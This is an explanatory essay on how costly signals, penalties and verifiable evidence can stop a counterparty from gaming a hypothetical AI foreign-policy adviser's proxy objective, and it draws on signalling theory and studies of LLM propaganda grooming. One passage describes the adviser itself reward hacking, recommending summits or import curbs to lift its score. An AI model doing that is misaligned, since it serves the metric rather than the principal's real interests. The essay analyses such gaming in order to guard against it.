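# Costly signals and verifiable evidence as defences against gaming an AI adviser's objective

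## What is an AI adviser's objective, and how can a counterparty game it?

An AI adviser is a software system that recommends policy to a human decision-maker. Its developers train or score it on an objective, a numerical rule for telling good advice from bad. Its principal is the government or organisation the adviser serves. Much policy advice, such as whether to renew a treaty with a neighbour, lift a tariff or sign a long supply contract, involves judging another party's conduct. The counterparty is the state or firm whose conduct the adviser assesses and which gains from a favourable recommendation.

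What a principal wants from a counterparty is usually hard to measure. A ministry wants an ally that will turn up in a war, and a company wants a supplier that will not cut corners when nobody is looking. Developers need a number, so they build the objective around a proxy, a measurable quantity that has tended to go along with what the principal wants. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the everyday examples of measuring test scores when we care about education and GDP when we care about welfare. A counterparty that knows which proxy the adviser uses can game it by raising the proxy without making the improvement it is meant to show. One proposed defence is to base the objective on evidence that a counterparty cannot easily fake, such as costly acts, inspections, independent measurements, or results that appear only years later.

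Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to turn an objective into behaviour. The system has a policy, a function with adjustable parameters that takes in a description of the situation and gives a probability to each possible recommendation. In training, the system picks a recommendation, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that recommendations with above-average reward become more probable in similar situations. A simple version of the update is θ ← θ + η(R − b)∇log π(a | x), where x is the situation, a the recommendation, π(a | x) its probability under the parameters θ, R the reward, b the average reward and η a small step size. The formula includes the reward but not the principal's real wishes, so after enough rounds the policy favours whatever raised R during training.

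### A foreign ministry's adviser

Suppose a foreign ministry uses an AI adviser to recommend, each quarter, how much market access and support to give a partner state. The developers give the adviser a reward R = wS + (1 − w)B, where S is an alliance-stability index, B is the trade balance with the partner, and w is a weight. The index combines things officials can count: high-level meetings, agreement in votes at international bodies, open disputes, and the partner's own reports on how far it has met its commitments.

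The partner is either reliable or opportunistic. A reliable partner will honour its commitments even when they become burdensome. An opportunistic one will take the access and drop the alliance when a better offer comes along. Both types want access, and the ministry cannot observe which type the partner is.

The adviser uses last quarter's index to make a recommendation, which is then graded using this quarter's index. An opportunist that raises the index after receiving access therefore looks reliable now and also trains the adviser to be generous towards partners that behave the same way.

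The partner can raise the index in three ways. The crudest is to falsify the record, for example by reporting that it met a defence-spending pledge when it did not, or by overstating what it bought from the ministry's country. This changes the data but not the partner's conduct, so a ministry that measures the quantity for itself can catch the lie.

Real but empty acts are harder to deal with. The partner hosts a summit, votes with the ministry on resolutions it cares little about, and places one large aircraft order in a quarter when the trade figure looks weak. Every entry in the record is true, so an auditor would find nothing wrong. Summits and shared votes were once evidence of good relations, because friendly states tended to meet and vote together. But a partner with no intention of standing by the alliance can supply both for little money.

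The partner can also time its good conduct to the scoring date. If the index counts disputes open on the last day of the quarter, a partner can keep twelve going for twelve weeks, suspend ten of them in the thirteenth, and get a score based on two. The record is accurate and the partner did suspend the disputes, but only for a week.

In all of these cases the partner manipulates the proxy, but the adviser can also raise its score on its own. Machine-learning researchers call it reward hacking when, as Neth puts it, maximising a simplified reward function leads to unexpected and often undesirable behaviour, and wireheading when a system manipulates the reward signal itself. The ministry's adviser might recommend a summit every month because summits count towards its score, or a brief curb on imports just before the quarter closes. Neither an honest partner nor better evidence about the partner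 would prevent this. But the two problems make each other worse. Rewarding the adviser when the index rises teaches it to favour partners whose index rises easily, and an opportunistic partner can make sure that its own index does.

### Goodhart's law

The general principle dates from 1975, when the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a pattern in the statistics is likely to break down when policymakers start using it as a means of control. In its popular version, a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can break the link between a goal G and a metric M.

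Regressional failure can occur without a bad actor. If M equals G plus random noise, selecting for high M also selects for high noise. A ministry that favours whichever of thirty partners has the highest index will, on average, get a partner less stable than its score indicates. This happens with any proxy, since none is exact. In the extremal form, a relationship that held over the ordinary range fails at unusual values. For example, two summits a year may accompany good relations, while twenty may accompany a crisis. In the causal form, the principal's own intervention breaks the link. Once the ministry starts arranging the summits itself, their number is no longer good evidence of the partner's attitude.

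The adversarial form matters here because another agent with its own goals causes the break. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In adversarial misalignment, the agent applies its own pressure, knowing which metric the regulator will later select on. In the cobra effect, the regulator has given the agent a reason to care about the metric. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Formally, the incentive changes the agent's goal from G_A to G_A + M. The agent then looks for a cause of the metric, Y, that it can change and that was constant or unobserved when the regulator worked out what the metric meant.

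The ministry's case is mostly a cobra effect. Market access is the reward, and Y could be the number of ceremonial visits, which states had less reason to inflate before visits earned tariff cuts. The developers cannot detect this problem in past data, which come from a period when nobody was trying to move the index. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) traces a broader set of failures to the same cause, models that do not fully account for what other agents do. These failures include adversarial misalignment, the spoofing or filtering of a system's inputs, and the outright co-option of its goal.

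Besides leading to misplaced access, gaming may make the partner's real conduct worse, because the acts that move the proxy use up money and attention. Neth examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which resources are limited and true value depends on more features than the proxy counts. In a two-feature example, the true value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the feasible states satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 with neither feature below zero. An optimiser that starts at (3, 3) and maximises x ends near (4.25, 0), so the true value falls from 6 to about 4.25. If x represents visible gestures and y represents military readiness, the partner has raised its index score but become a worse ally.

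Starting from (2, 2), worth 4, the same optimisation ends at the same point but produces a small gain instead of damage, because y cannot fall below zero. This calculation values a gesture as much as a unit of readiness. If a gesture is worth less than about 0.89 of a unit of readiness, the gain becomes a loss, and most ministries would surely put the ratio well below that.

### Cheap talk

The least expensive thing that a partner can offer is an assurance. Game theorists call a message cheap talk when sending it costs nothing and commits the sender to nothing. Its weakness follows from Bayes' rule. Let p be the ministry's initial probability that the partner is reliable, r the probability that a reliable partner would send the message, and q the probability that an opportunist would. After receiving the message, the ministry should put the probability of reliability at

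pr / (pr + (1 − p)q).

Take p = 0.5. If both types always promise loyalty, r and q are both 1 and the answer is still 0.5, so the ministry has learned nothing. If only one opportunist in five would make the promise, while the loyal type still always does, the answer rises to about 0.83. For a given p, the answer depends only on the ratio of r to q. When promising has no downside and both types want access, an opportunist has no reason to keep quiet, so the ratio goes to one.

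Messages that require no sacrifice to send can still be informative when the sender and receiver want the same thing. A partner trying to avoid a collision has no motive to lie to the ministry about where its ships will be. Assurances of loyalty are different because an opportunist gains by giving the same assurances as everyone else.

Actions can be nearly as uninformative as words. Voting for a resolution that will pass anyway requires almost no sacrifice, so both types will do it, and the calculation gives the same result as it did for the promise. An action is informative to the extent that an opportunist would have to give up too much to copy it, which is the idea behind costly signals.

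### How far such advisers exist

Public sources show no government training or scoring an AI adviser on alliance stability, the trade balance or a similar measure of another state's conduct, though a classified or private system could exist. The ministry in the example is hypothetical.

Foreign ministries have language models for research and drafting. StateChat, the US State Department's internal chatbot, had more than 62,000 users by June 2026, according to a department playbook described in IBTimes UK's *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook* (2026). It can draw on internal cables and official reports. The department is also exploring agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Its acting chief data and AI officer, Amy Ritualo, said in April 2026 that agents would not make foreign-policy decisions but could stress-test policies, as reported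 in FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on 'high-volume workflows'* (2026). Finland's foreign ministry has begun piloting an assistant for classified material, according to Helsinki Times' *Foreign Ministry introduces secure AI system for classified government data* (2026). An opinion column, Mint's *Singapore's top diplomat has been talking about the uses of AI*, lists modelling negotiating scenarios among governments' current uses of AI.

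None of these tools has the reward described in the ministry example, but some of the inputs in that example already exist. When a diplomat reports an ambassador's assurances in a cable, a chatbot with access to cables may summarise those assurances for the next official who asks about that country.

The closest thing to a test of foreign-policy advice is a benchmark from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) used 400 expert-written scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliance dynamics. They swapped country names to turn these into 66,473 multiple-choice questions, which they put to seven language models. An alliance question might ask whether a state should balance against a rising neighbour or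 side with it.

In the two-option escalation scenarios in CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17 per cent of the time and a small Llama 3.1 model about 45 per cent. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* reports that all the models leaned towards cooperation, particularly when advising the United States and the United Kingdom. A later version by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, adds DeepSeek V3, which falls in the more escalatory group. These models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

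Jensen and colleagues stress that the benchmark has no ground truth, since foreign-policy questions often have no objectively correct answer. They can therefore report what a model prefers but cannot grade it as right or wrong. Anyone who wanted to train an adviser would need a source of grades, and an index could supply one. The scenarios are also fixed text. No counterparty reads the model's answers and changes its behaviour in response, so the results don't show how easily one could game the advice.

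The evidence on deliberate influence comes from public chatbots. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* describes "LLM grooming", the mass production of false narratives online to change what large language models tell people. Its main case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that publishes more than three million pro-Russian articles a year through pages that human readers can barely use. Harvard Gazette's *Worried about how AI may affect foreign policy?* (2026) reports a forecast by the security expert Bruce Schneier, who told a Harvard panel that any AI system making recommendations to a government "will be hacked". He also said that Russian attacks on AI training data are already happening, but the article gives no case of an attack on a system that officials use.

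Whether grooming works seems to depend on the subject. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the US broadcaster NPR and the ratings firm NewsGuard. Popular chatbots mostly debunked Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested topics with little or no mainstream coverage and found much worse results. About 70 per cent of the 128 answers counted for each of two models repeated disputed or false claims from Kremlin-directed or pro-Kremlin websites. The most likely explanation for the difference is that a chatbot can find a rebuttal only if somebody has published one.

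An assistant's answers can also vary with the language of the question, and here intent is harder to establish. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6 per cent of Russian-language answers, compared with 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. The share did not rise as the vote approached, so the researchers attribute the difference mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a *Nature* article that found a similar pattern across 37 countries. Where the state controls more of the media, models portray the government more favourably in the country's own language. The researchers suspect that this is a by-product of training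 rather than the result of a campaign.

Independent coverage may well be thin on a ministry's questions about a small partner country, such as whether a port expansion is on schedule or a provincial election was clean, and the partner's government may supply much of the local-language text. That government could then falsify the record an adviser reads without altering any official statistics.

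## When does the cost of a signal make it believable?

A costly signal is an observable act that is worth its cost to one type of sender but not to another. If the types therefore act differently, a receiver can tell them apart, which game theorists call separation. The standard account comes from the economics of hiring. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers an employer who can see how much education job applicants have but not how productive they are.

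### Spence's condition

In Spence's example, one group of workers produces 1, another produces 2, and education doesn't make anyone more productive. Reaching a level y of education costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2, counting time and effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching y* raises a worker's wage by 1. That isn't worth the cost to a less productive worker if y* is above 1, but it is worth it to a more productive worker if y* is below 2, because their cost is only y*/2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. The employer finds that the educated workers it hired are the more productive ones, so it has no reason to change the rule.

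The sorting works because the signal costs more for the people the employer wants to screen out. If education cost both groups the same amount, y, any threshold that attracted one group would attract the other.

The ministry can use the same arithmetic on its partner. Suppose the signal is joint naval patrols at the partner's expense. Each month of patrols costs a reliable partner 1 but an opportunist 2, because the patrols also offend the rival power with which the opportunist hopes to strike a better deal. The ministry grants a concession, worth 10 to either type, to any partner that patrols for at least s months. Qualifying would cost an opportunist 2s, so it stays out once s reaches 5 (assuming it won't cheat just to break even). A reliable partner takes part as long as s is no more than 10. The patrols therefore separate the two types if the ministry requires between 5 and 10 months.

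Doubling the concession to 20 moves the range to between 10 and 20 units, so the minimum doubles too. An adviser could easily get this wrong if it had learned from years of small concessions that seven months of patrols indicate a reliable partner. It would apply the same lesson to a concession worth 20, even though an opportunist would accept a cost of 14 to get it. Seven months of patrols would then no longer distinguish a reliable partner from an opportunist.

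Making a signal bigger than the minimum adds no information. Spence writes that raising the threshold improves the sorting "not one bit" and simply uses up resources. When the threshold is 5, a partner that sends 9 units is no more certain to be reliable than one that sends 5, and it has used up 9 of the 10 it stood to gain. An objective that awards points for every unit would still rank the first partner higher.

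A difference in costs is also not enough. In Spence's example, education comes only in amounts of one or three units. One unit is too little to deter the less productive group, and three units cost the productive group more than they gain. Many acts between states also come only in fixed sizes. If the partner can offer either a port visit worth four units or a permanent base worth twelve, neither will separate the types, even though each costs the opportunist twice as much.

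A costly requirement also may not separate reliable partners from opportunists. Suppose half of all partners are reliable, and the ministry gives a concession worth 5 to anyone who sends two units and nothing to anyone who doesn't. An opportunist gains 5 at a cost of 4, so both types send the signal and the ministry learns nothing. No partner can stop on its own without losing the concession. Spence found a similar result in his job-market model, where employers can go on demanding a qualification from which they learn nothing. An annual summit that every partner attends may well be such a requirement.

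The ministry may not discover such mistakes from experience. If it refuses every partner below the threshold, it never sees how those partners would have behaved, and Spence points out that beliefs about cases that never arise can persist indefinitely. An adviser trained on the results of its own recommendations has the same gap in its data.

### When the opportunist has more to gain

So far both types have valued the concession equally. More generally, suppose the ministry's response is worth V to a type and each unit of the signal costs it c. The type will send up to V/c units to get the response. A reliable partner can set itself apart only if its V/c is at least as high as the opportunist's, so the types must differ in what the signal costs them or in what they gain from being believed.

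Now suppose a unit of patrols costs both types 1, and the concession is worth 10 to the reliable partner and 15 to the opportunist, which plans to resell the ministry's technology to a rival. The opportunist will send any signal that the reliable partner is willing to send. Only the opportunist would send between 10 and 15 units to win the concession, but a ministry that understood this would refuse it, and then the opportunist wouldn't send them either, so no signal separates the types. An adviser that scored partners by the size of their signals would do worse than if it had learned nothing, because the opportunist could send 11 units, more than any reliable partner would.

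A sunk cost shows how much a partner wants the response, which in some disputes is what the receiver needs to know. A state that threatens to fight for an island, for example, is trying to prove that it values the island highly, and spending money is decent evidence of that. But the ministry needs to know whether a partner will keep its promise. A sunk cost doesn't show this, because a partner that plans to break its promise may want to be believed even more than an honest one does.

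The gap can also favour the honest partner. A reliable state might expect to use its market access for twenty years, while an opportunist expects to lose it after two. If each unit of signal costs both partners 1, and the reliable partner stands to gain 15 and the opportunist 10, only the reliable partner benefits from sending a signal of between 10 and 15 units. The ministry therefore needs some idea of what each type would do with the concession before it can interpret how much a partner spent to get it, and patrol records alone don't provide that information.

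Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe a case in which cost would not make a signal believable. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A restrained United States and an aggressive one would both want to avoid a preventive attack while they were building the technology, but the aggressive one would have more to gain, since it could go on to dominate everyone else. Patell and Guest conclude that an aggressive government would always be willing to match whatever a restrained one had spent on showing good faith.

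### Sinking costs and tying hands

If the size of a signal's cost can't expose a liar, the conditions under which the sender bears it might. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make a threat or commitment credible. Sinking costs means spending resources now that can't be recovered whatever happens later, as when a government mobilises troops. Tying hands means arranging to suffer a loss later only if one breaks one's word. Fearon's main example is audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home when they fail to carry out a public commitment. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies the same distinction to international bodies, which might influence a state by creating commitments or by serving as costly signals.

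In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning that they never create the costs and then back down when challenged. They also do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

Both parts of that second result depend on when the government incurs the signal's cost. A government that sinks costs has spent the money even if nobody ever challenges it. One that ties its hands incurs the cost only if it is challenged and then yields. If an adversary attacks anyway, that cost may make yielding worse than fighting for a government that would otherwise have yielded.

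In the ministry example, the partner could sign an agreement with a penalty K for breaking it. An opportunist that takes the concession and breaks its word gets 10 − pK on average, where p is now the probability that somebody enforces the penalty. Cheating is therefore unprofitable if pK is at least 10. K has to be at least 20 if enforcement is an even chance, and at least 100 if courts or allies would act only one time in ten. At one in ten, a penalty of 50 is an expected loss of only 5.

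A penalty of this sort falls on those who cheat, so it creates the difference in costs that Spence's condition requires even if the reliable partner is no richer or keener. The difference shrinks if enforcement is prone to error. Suppose a partner that kept its word still has a 5 per cent chance of being punished. Its expected loss is 1 if K is 20, but 5 if K is 100, which is half the value of the concession. Weak enforcement therefore hurts honest partners too, because it requires a penalty so large that a wrongful finding becomes a serious risk.

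Tying hands can also turn an opportunist into an acceptable partner. If honouring the agreement would cost the opportunist 6, it still makes 4 by signing and complying, and a large enough penalty stops it from making more by cheating. The ministry then gets the conduct it was paying for, even though it hasn't found an honest partner, but only for as long as the penalty lasts.

Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, work out both effects for a defender facing a possible attack. The defender is either resolved (it will fight if attacked) or unresolved. Suppose the territory is worth 6 to an unresolved defender, and two thirds of possible challengers would stay away if they were sure of a fight. Looking resolved is then worth 4 to the unresolved defender, so a resolved one must sink at least 4 to distinguish itself. An audience cost must be 12 to have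 the same effect, because the defender faces it only in the one case in three where the challenger attacks anyway. This is the pK condition again, with K at 12 and p at one third. A smaller audience cost may be enough if it makes even the unresolved defender prefer fighting to backing down.

Fearon's result that nobody bluffs holds only if the available penalties are large enough. When audience costs are limited, Sawada and colleagues find that an unresolved defender sometimes makes the same commitment as a resolved one and then backs down. If the limit is low enough, both types always make the commitment, so the challenger learns nothing from it. War also becomes more likely than with sunk costs, because challengers who suspect a bluff sometimes attack a defender who was serious. Similarly, a partner that accepts an expected penalty of 6 to get a concession worth 10 tells the ministry very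 little.

### Four kinds of cost

Fearon's two mechanisms differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on its later conduct. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these two distinctions give four combinations. The other two are installment costs, which the sender will incur in the future whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it incurs now but can offset later by keeping its word. The table gives an example of each for a state trying to show that it will defend an ally.

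| | Price is the same whatever the state does later | Price depends on whether the state keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| State pays now | Sunk cost: building a military base on the ally's territory | Reducible cost: building civilian shelters at home, which lower the cost of fighting beside the ally |
| State pays later | Installment cost: staffing and maintaining the base every year | Tied-hands cost: a public defence pledge that would damage leaders who broke it |

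Installment costs can be large compared with the visible initial outlay. Quek cites US Defense Department figures of $384 million in total for building specialised nuclear storage at existing airbases abroad. He estimates that maintaining one such base costs around $260 million a year, so its upkeep alone would exceed the total construction cost within eighteen months.

However, a state can often stop paying. Quek distinguishes installments that a future government could cancel from those the sender cannot escape, perhaps because dismantling a base would cost more than running it. A cancellable payment is a weaker promise and may need a penalty to back it up. But the ministry can monitor whether the payments continue. If a partner stops maintaining its base, it reveals a change of priorities that a one-off payment five years earlier would not.

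Reducible costs help explain why some inexpensive signals seem to be believed. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States evacuated the families of its personnel at Guantanamo Bay, which did little to improve its chances of winning a war but reduced its likely losses if war came. Soviet intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Quek notes that this report was among the key pieces of intelligence Khrushchev received just before he proposed a peaceful settlement. Khrushchev had also learned that US forces had moved to a higher state of alert, so we can't tell from this episode how much the hospital report mattered on its own.

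Those examples all make a threat to fight easier to carry out. For a promise, the closest equivalent is a deposit that the partner gets back if it keeps its word. The partner could place assets worth 10 with a neutral bank before it receives the concession. If the bank is certain to hand them over after a breach, the partner no longer gains by cheating. An honest partner loses only the use of its assets while the bank holds them. A deposit also avoids much of the enforcement problem, because nobody has to extract money from a government that has already abandoned the agreement. Somebody still has to decide whether the partner broke it.

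Real acts rarely fit into one category. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) reviewed the examples of sunk-cost signals in the mainstream international relations literature and found almost no clear-cut cases. Mobilisation is the usual example, but Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, shows that it both sinks costs and ties hands. A state pays for its troops whatever happens, but having them ready also improves its chances in a war, which makes fighting more attractive relative to backing down.

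For example, suppose a state values a territory at 60, would lose 20 by fighting, and faces a rival with 10 units of forces. In Slantchev's model, if striking first brings no advantage, the state's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' total forces. With 5 units, it wins one time in three, so it expects to gain 20 and lose 20 by fighting, which is no better than giving in. With 10 units, it wins half the time, so fighting is worth 30 − 20 = 10 more than giving in, and the state will fight. The money it spent on the forces doesn't affect this comparison because that money is gone either way.

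The size of a mobilisation is therefore a poor guide to the danger of war. In Slantchev's model, a challenger that cares little about the territory doesn't mobilise, one that cares moderately mobilises and attacks, and one that cares a great deal mobilises so heavily that the defender gives way without a war. Two states that are unsure of each other can also build up forces until each knows the other will fight and neither wants to retreat. Slantchev notes that Morrow had earlier modelled alliances as having a dual role too, because they raise the expected value of war and lower the value of the status quo.

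An adviser that recorded only the price of each act would miss all of this. It would give ten million spent on a parade the same score as ten million spent on interoperable radios. The radios also make it easier for the partner to fight alongside the ministry's forces, so they change what the partner is likely to do in a conflict.

### When doing nothing is the stronger signal

In all these cases, a signal has to cost enough to discourage imitation. Sawada and colleagues show that this requirement disappears if a state can bind itself to a signalling rule before it knows how resolved it will be. The rule might be a law or an automated system that takes one action if the state turns out to be resolved and another if not. The state can still choose whether to fight or back down, but it can no longer choose its signal.

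If nobody can break the rule, a sender in the unresolved state cannot imitate one in the resolved state, however little the action costs. A sender in the resolved state can therefore use the least costly action that an observer can distinguish from doing nothing.

The meaning of the act can also reverse. Suppose a state is 90 per cent likely to be resolved and the least costly visible act costs 0.1. The expected cost is 0.09 if the resolved type performs the act and 0.01 if the unresolved type does. The state minimises its expected cost by assigning the act to the less likely type, so here the unresolved type performs it and the resolved type does nothing. In the model, the reversal happens once resolve is more likely than not. Without a rule, if a resolved state had to incur a sunk cost of 5 to deter imitation, the expected cost would be 4.5.

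An adviser hard-coded to read cost as resolve would get such a state backwards. It would mark down the ally that had done nothing because it was ready to fight, and reward the one whose own law had just shown that it would not fight. The adviser could also go wrong when cost did signal resolve. If it expected a resolved ally to spend at least 5, it would dismiss an informative act that cost 0.1.

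To avoid these mistakes, the adviser would have to know the rule and whether the government can evade it. This matters most under a reversed rule, because a government that lacks resolve can look resolved just by skipping the payment. If the adviser had learned about such rules, a counterparty could exploit that by publishing one and quietly ignoring it. The ministry would usually face rules that a government can change or override, a case that Sawada and colleagues leave for future research.

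Their examples of existing institutions are only partial matches. The US DEFCON system links levels of threat to set military preparations. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that lowering the alert would be a sign to the Soviet Union, although maintaining it was using up spare parts. This response was planned, costly and visible, but officials chose the level as they went along. More activity also suggested more resolve, as it ordinarily does, and the reversal of that meaning remains a theoretical result.

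It also requires that the sender gain, on average, from having its type known. Sawada and colleagues show that this holds in their deterrence model for several common distributions of the value challengers place on the territory, when that value is high enough relative to the cost of war. It may not hold for the ministry's partner. If the ministry would grant the full concession to any partner it thought 90 per cent likely to be reliable, the partner would only lose by adopting a rule that revealed it as unreliable in the other 10 per cent of cases.

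Noam Reich, a political scientist at Yale, proposes a theory of "dynamic screening", in which states learn about each other's resolve over the course of a crisis. He predicts that resolved states won't bother with sunk costs or audience costs, so other countries will take an investment in diplomacy as a sign of hesitation. If he is right, repeated costly signals could also count against a partner when no law gives them that meaning.

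### When the stakes outgrow the penalty

Sunk costs fail when a dishonest partner has more to gain, and tied hands work only while the expected penalty is large enough to offset the prize. Patell and Guest consider enormous prizes, such as a "decisive strategic advantage" that would let one state secure its preferred outcomes and hold that position indefinitely. They stress that AI may never make this possible, but rivals could still fear it enough to attack first.

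They describe two problems. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that costs that look substantial today may look trivial to a state that has since become much more powerful. Audience costs are especially vulnerable. Voters may not want to punish a leader who broke a promise to a foreign adversary and won, and foreign governments may no longer be able to punish anyone. In the notation used for the ministry, the stakes rise while p, the chance of enforcement, falls. If the gain from cheating goes from 10 to 100 and p drops from one half to one tenth, the necessary penalty goes from 20 to 1,000.

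The other difficulty, the type shift problem, is that a state's intentions can change. Leaders lose elections, and those who stay may want different things once they have more power. Suppose a signal proves that the current government is reliable, but there is a 30 per cent chance that an opportunistic government will replace it before the ministry needs help. The ministry should put the probability of getting that help at no more than about 70 per cent. Today's leaders could not raise that figure by paying more, but a penalty that bound the state under any government could raise it.

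A state could back a commitment by placing resources in escrow, which it would forfeit if it broke the commitment. Patell and Guest consider such deposits among the more promising options because they don't rely on an angry public or on foreign governments keeping their leverage. The deposit would still have to outweigh the gain from breaking the commitment, and governments have little experience with such arrangements. A more drastic approach is to remove the option of cheating, for example by building AI systems that could not or would not help to threaten another country's survival. Patell and Guest think this would be very hard to achieve and even harder for a rival to verify.

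The requirement is less strict when the other side is already uncertain. A rival that doubts whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether the United States would abuse it, may need only modest reassurance to decide against an attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several measures that would each be inadequate alone.

The ministry has an easier remedy, because it decides how much to put at stake. It could divide access worth 100 into ten portions worth 10 each, release them one at a time, and stop if the partner breaks its word. An opportunist could then gain no more than one portion by cheating, and an expected penalty of 10 would offset that gain. Honest partners would wait longer for the full benefit, and the ministry would still have to notice a breach before releasing the next portion.

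## Do costly signals work on real people, states and language models?

In Spence's and Fearon's models, receivers work out what a signal would have cost each type of sender and draw the correct conclusion, but real receivers may not. An AI adviser trained on officials' past judgements of which partners were credible will learn the officials' mistakes too. An adviser built on a language model may also make its own mistakes.

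### What people make of a signal's cost

In December 2017, Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read that Country X was threatening to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The rest of the description varied with the kind of cost. In the reducible-cost version, X would get back everything it had paid if it carried out the threat.

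Quek set the cost at 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly, and asked how likely X was to follow through if Z did not withdraw. The table gives the average answers on a scale from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
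| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

With sunk costs, tied hands and installments, a cost of 2 made the threat no more believable than a cost of 0. The averages dipped, but by amounts that chance could explain. Raising the cost from 2 to 10 increased credibility in all three. The evidence is weakest for installments, where a cost of 10 scored only 0.35 higher than a cost of 0. A gap at least that large would occur about 15 per cent of the time if cost made no difference. Quek suggests that people discount future payments.

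The threshold is a problem for an index that adds up gestures. If the ministry's index gives one point per unit of cost, five gestures costing 2 each score the same as one costing 10. Quek didn't test bundles of gestures, but a single small one did not increase credibility in these three experiments. Signalling theory supports the participants' judgement, because an opportunist can also afford any gesture below the threshold.

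Adding up gestures is harmless if the ministry grants nothing until the total reaches the threshold. It fails if the adviser recommends a little more access after every gesture, because an opportunist who gains access worth 3 from a gesture that costs 2 will profit from repeating it for as long as the adviser keeps rewarding it.

Reducible costs look like the exception, since credibility rose at each step, and Quek concludes that they alone work even when they are low. That conclusion depends heavily on the ratings at a cost of 0, where all four descriptions amount to the same free threat. Those ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, most likely because of the wording, since participants were assigned to the versions at random. That gap of 1.34 points is larger than the 0.85 that a sunk cost of 10 added.

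At a cost of 2, the reducible version scored slightly lower than tied hands. At 10 the two were almost level, as they should be, because in both versions X ends up 10 worse off if Z stays and X backs down. A ministry therefore shouldn't conclude from this experiment that a small refundable deposit is especially persuasive.

These are opinions about an imaginary country, and participants lost nothing by giving a wrong answer. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, used games with incentives, in which some players sent threats and others decided whether to give way. He chose the payoffs so that, in theory, a sunk cost of 2 would separate resolved senders from unresolved ones. Senders behaved roughly as the theory predicts, with those randomly given high resolve more likely to pay. But receivers were just as likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid. A free threat deterred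 51 per cent of receivers in an online version and 56 per cent in a laboratory version at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The payment contained information that the receivers didn't use. An adviser trained to copy the receivers would learn to ignore it too. An adviser trained on what the senders later did could outperform the receivers, if its developers had reliable records of that behaviour.

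*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, whose experience might help them read signals better than online volunteers. Sunk costs and tied hands both affected how resolved a state appeared, to the politicians and to the public alike. This may not conflict with Quek's results, because his games used a low sunk cost while a vignette can describe a large one, and because it is easier to call a threat credible than to give way to it. Experiments that compare one costly signal with a free signal or none can't reveal a kink.

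The Knesset members disagreed, however, about how credible a signal was. Their judgments varied with their foreign-policy dispositions, and their military or political experience did not explain the differences. If the ministry's training data consist of officials' ratings, how the adviser interprets a naval patrol will depend on whose ratings the developers collected. A new government with a different outlook might consider the same ratings wrong.

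Most of this work concerns threats, but the ministry wants to know whether a partner's friendly acts are sincere, and people seem harder to convince of that. *Quick on the Draw* describes a survey experiment on a representative sample of the US public. Mobilising a small part of an army convinced respondents of hostile intent, but withdrawing even a large part did not convince them of conciliatory intent. An adviser that learned this habit would be hard to fool with a staged withdrawal, but it would also give an honest partner little reason to make a real one.

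### What the historical record can show

Governments face higher stakes than survey participants, so historians and political scientists have looked for costly signals in real crises. The main dispute is over audience costs. Quek quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who examined a dozen great-power crises and reported in 2012 "little evidence" that audience costs had played a crucial role in any of them. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard reached a similarly sceptical view from case studies in 2011.

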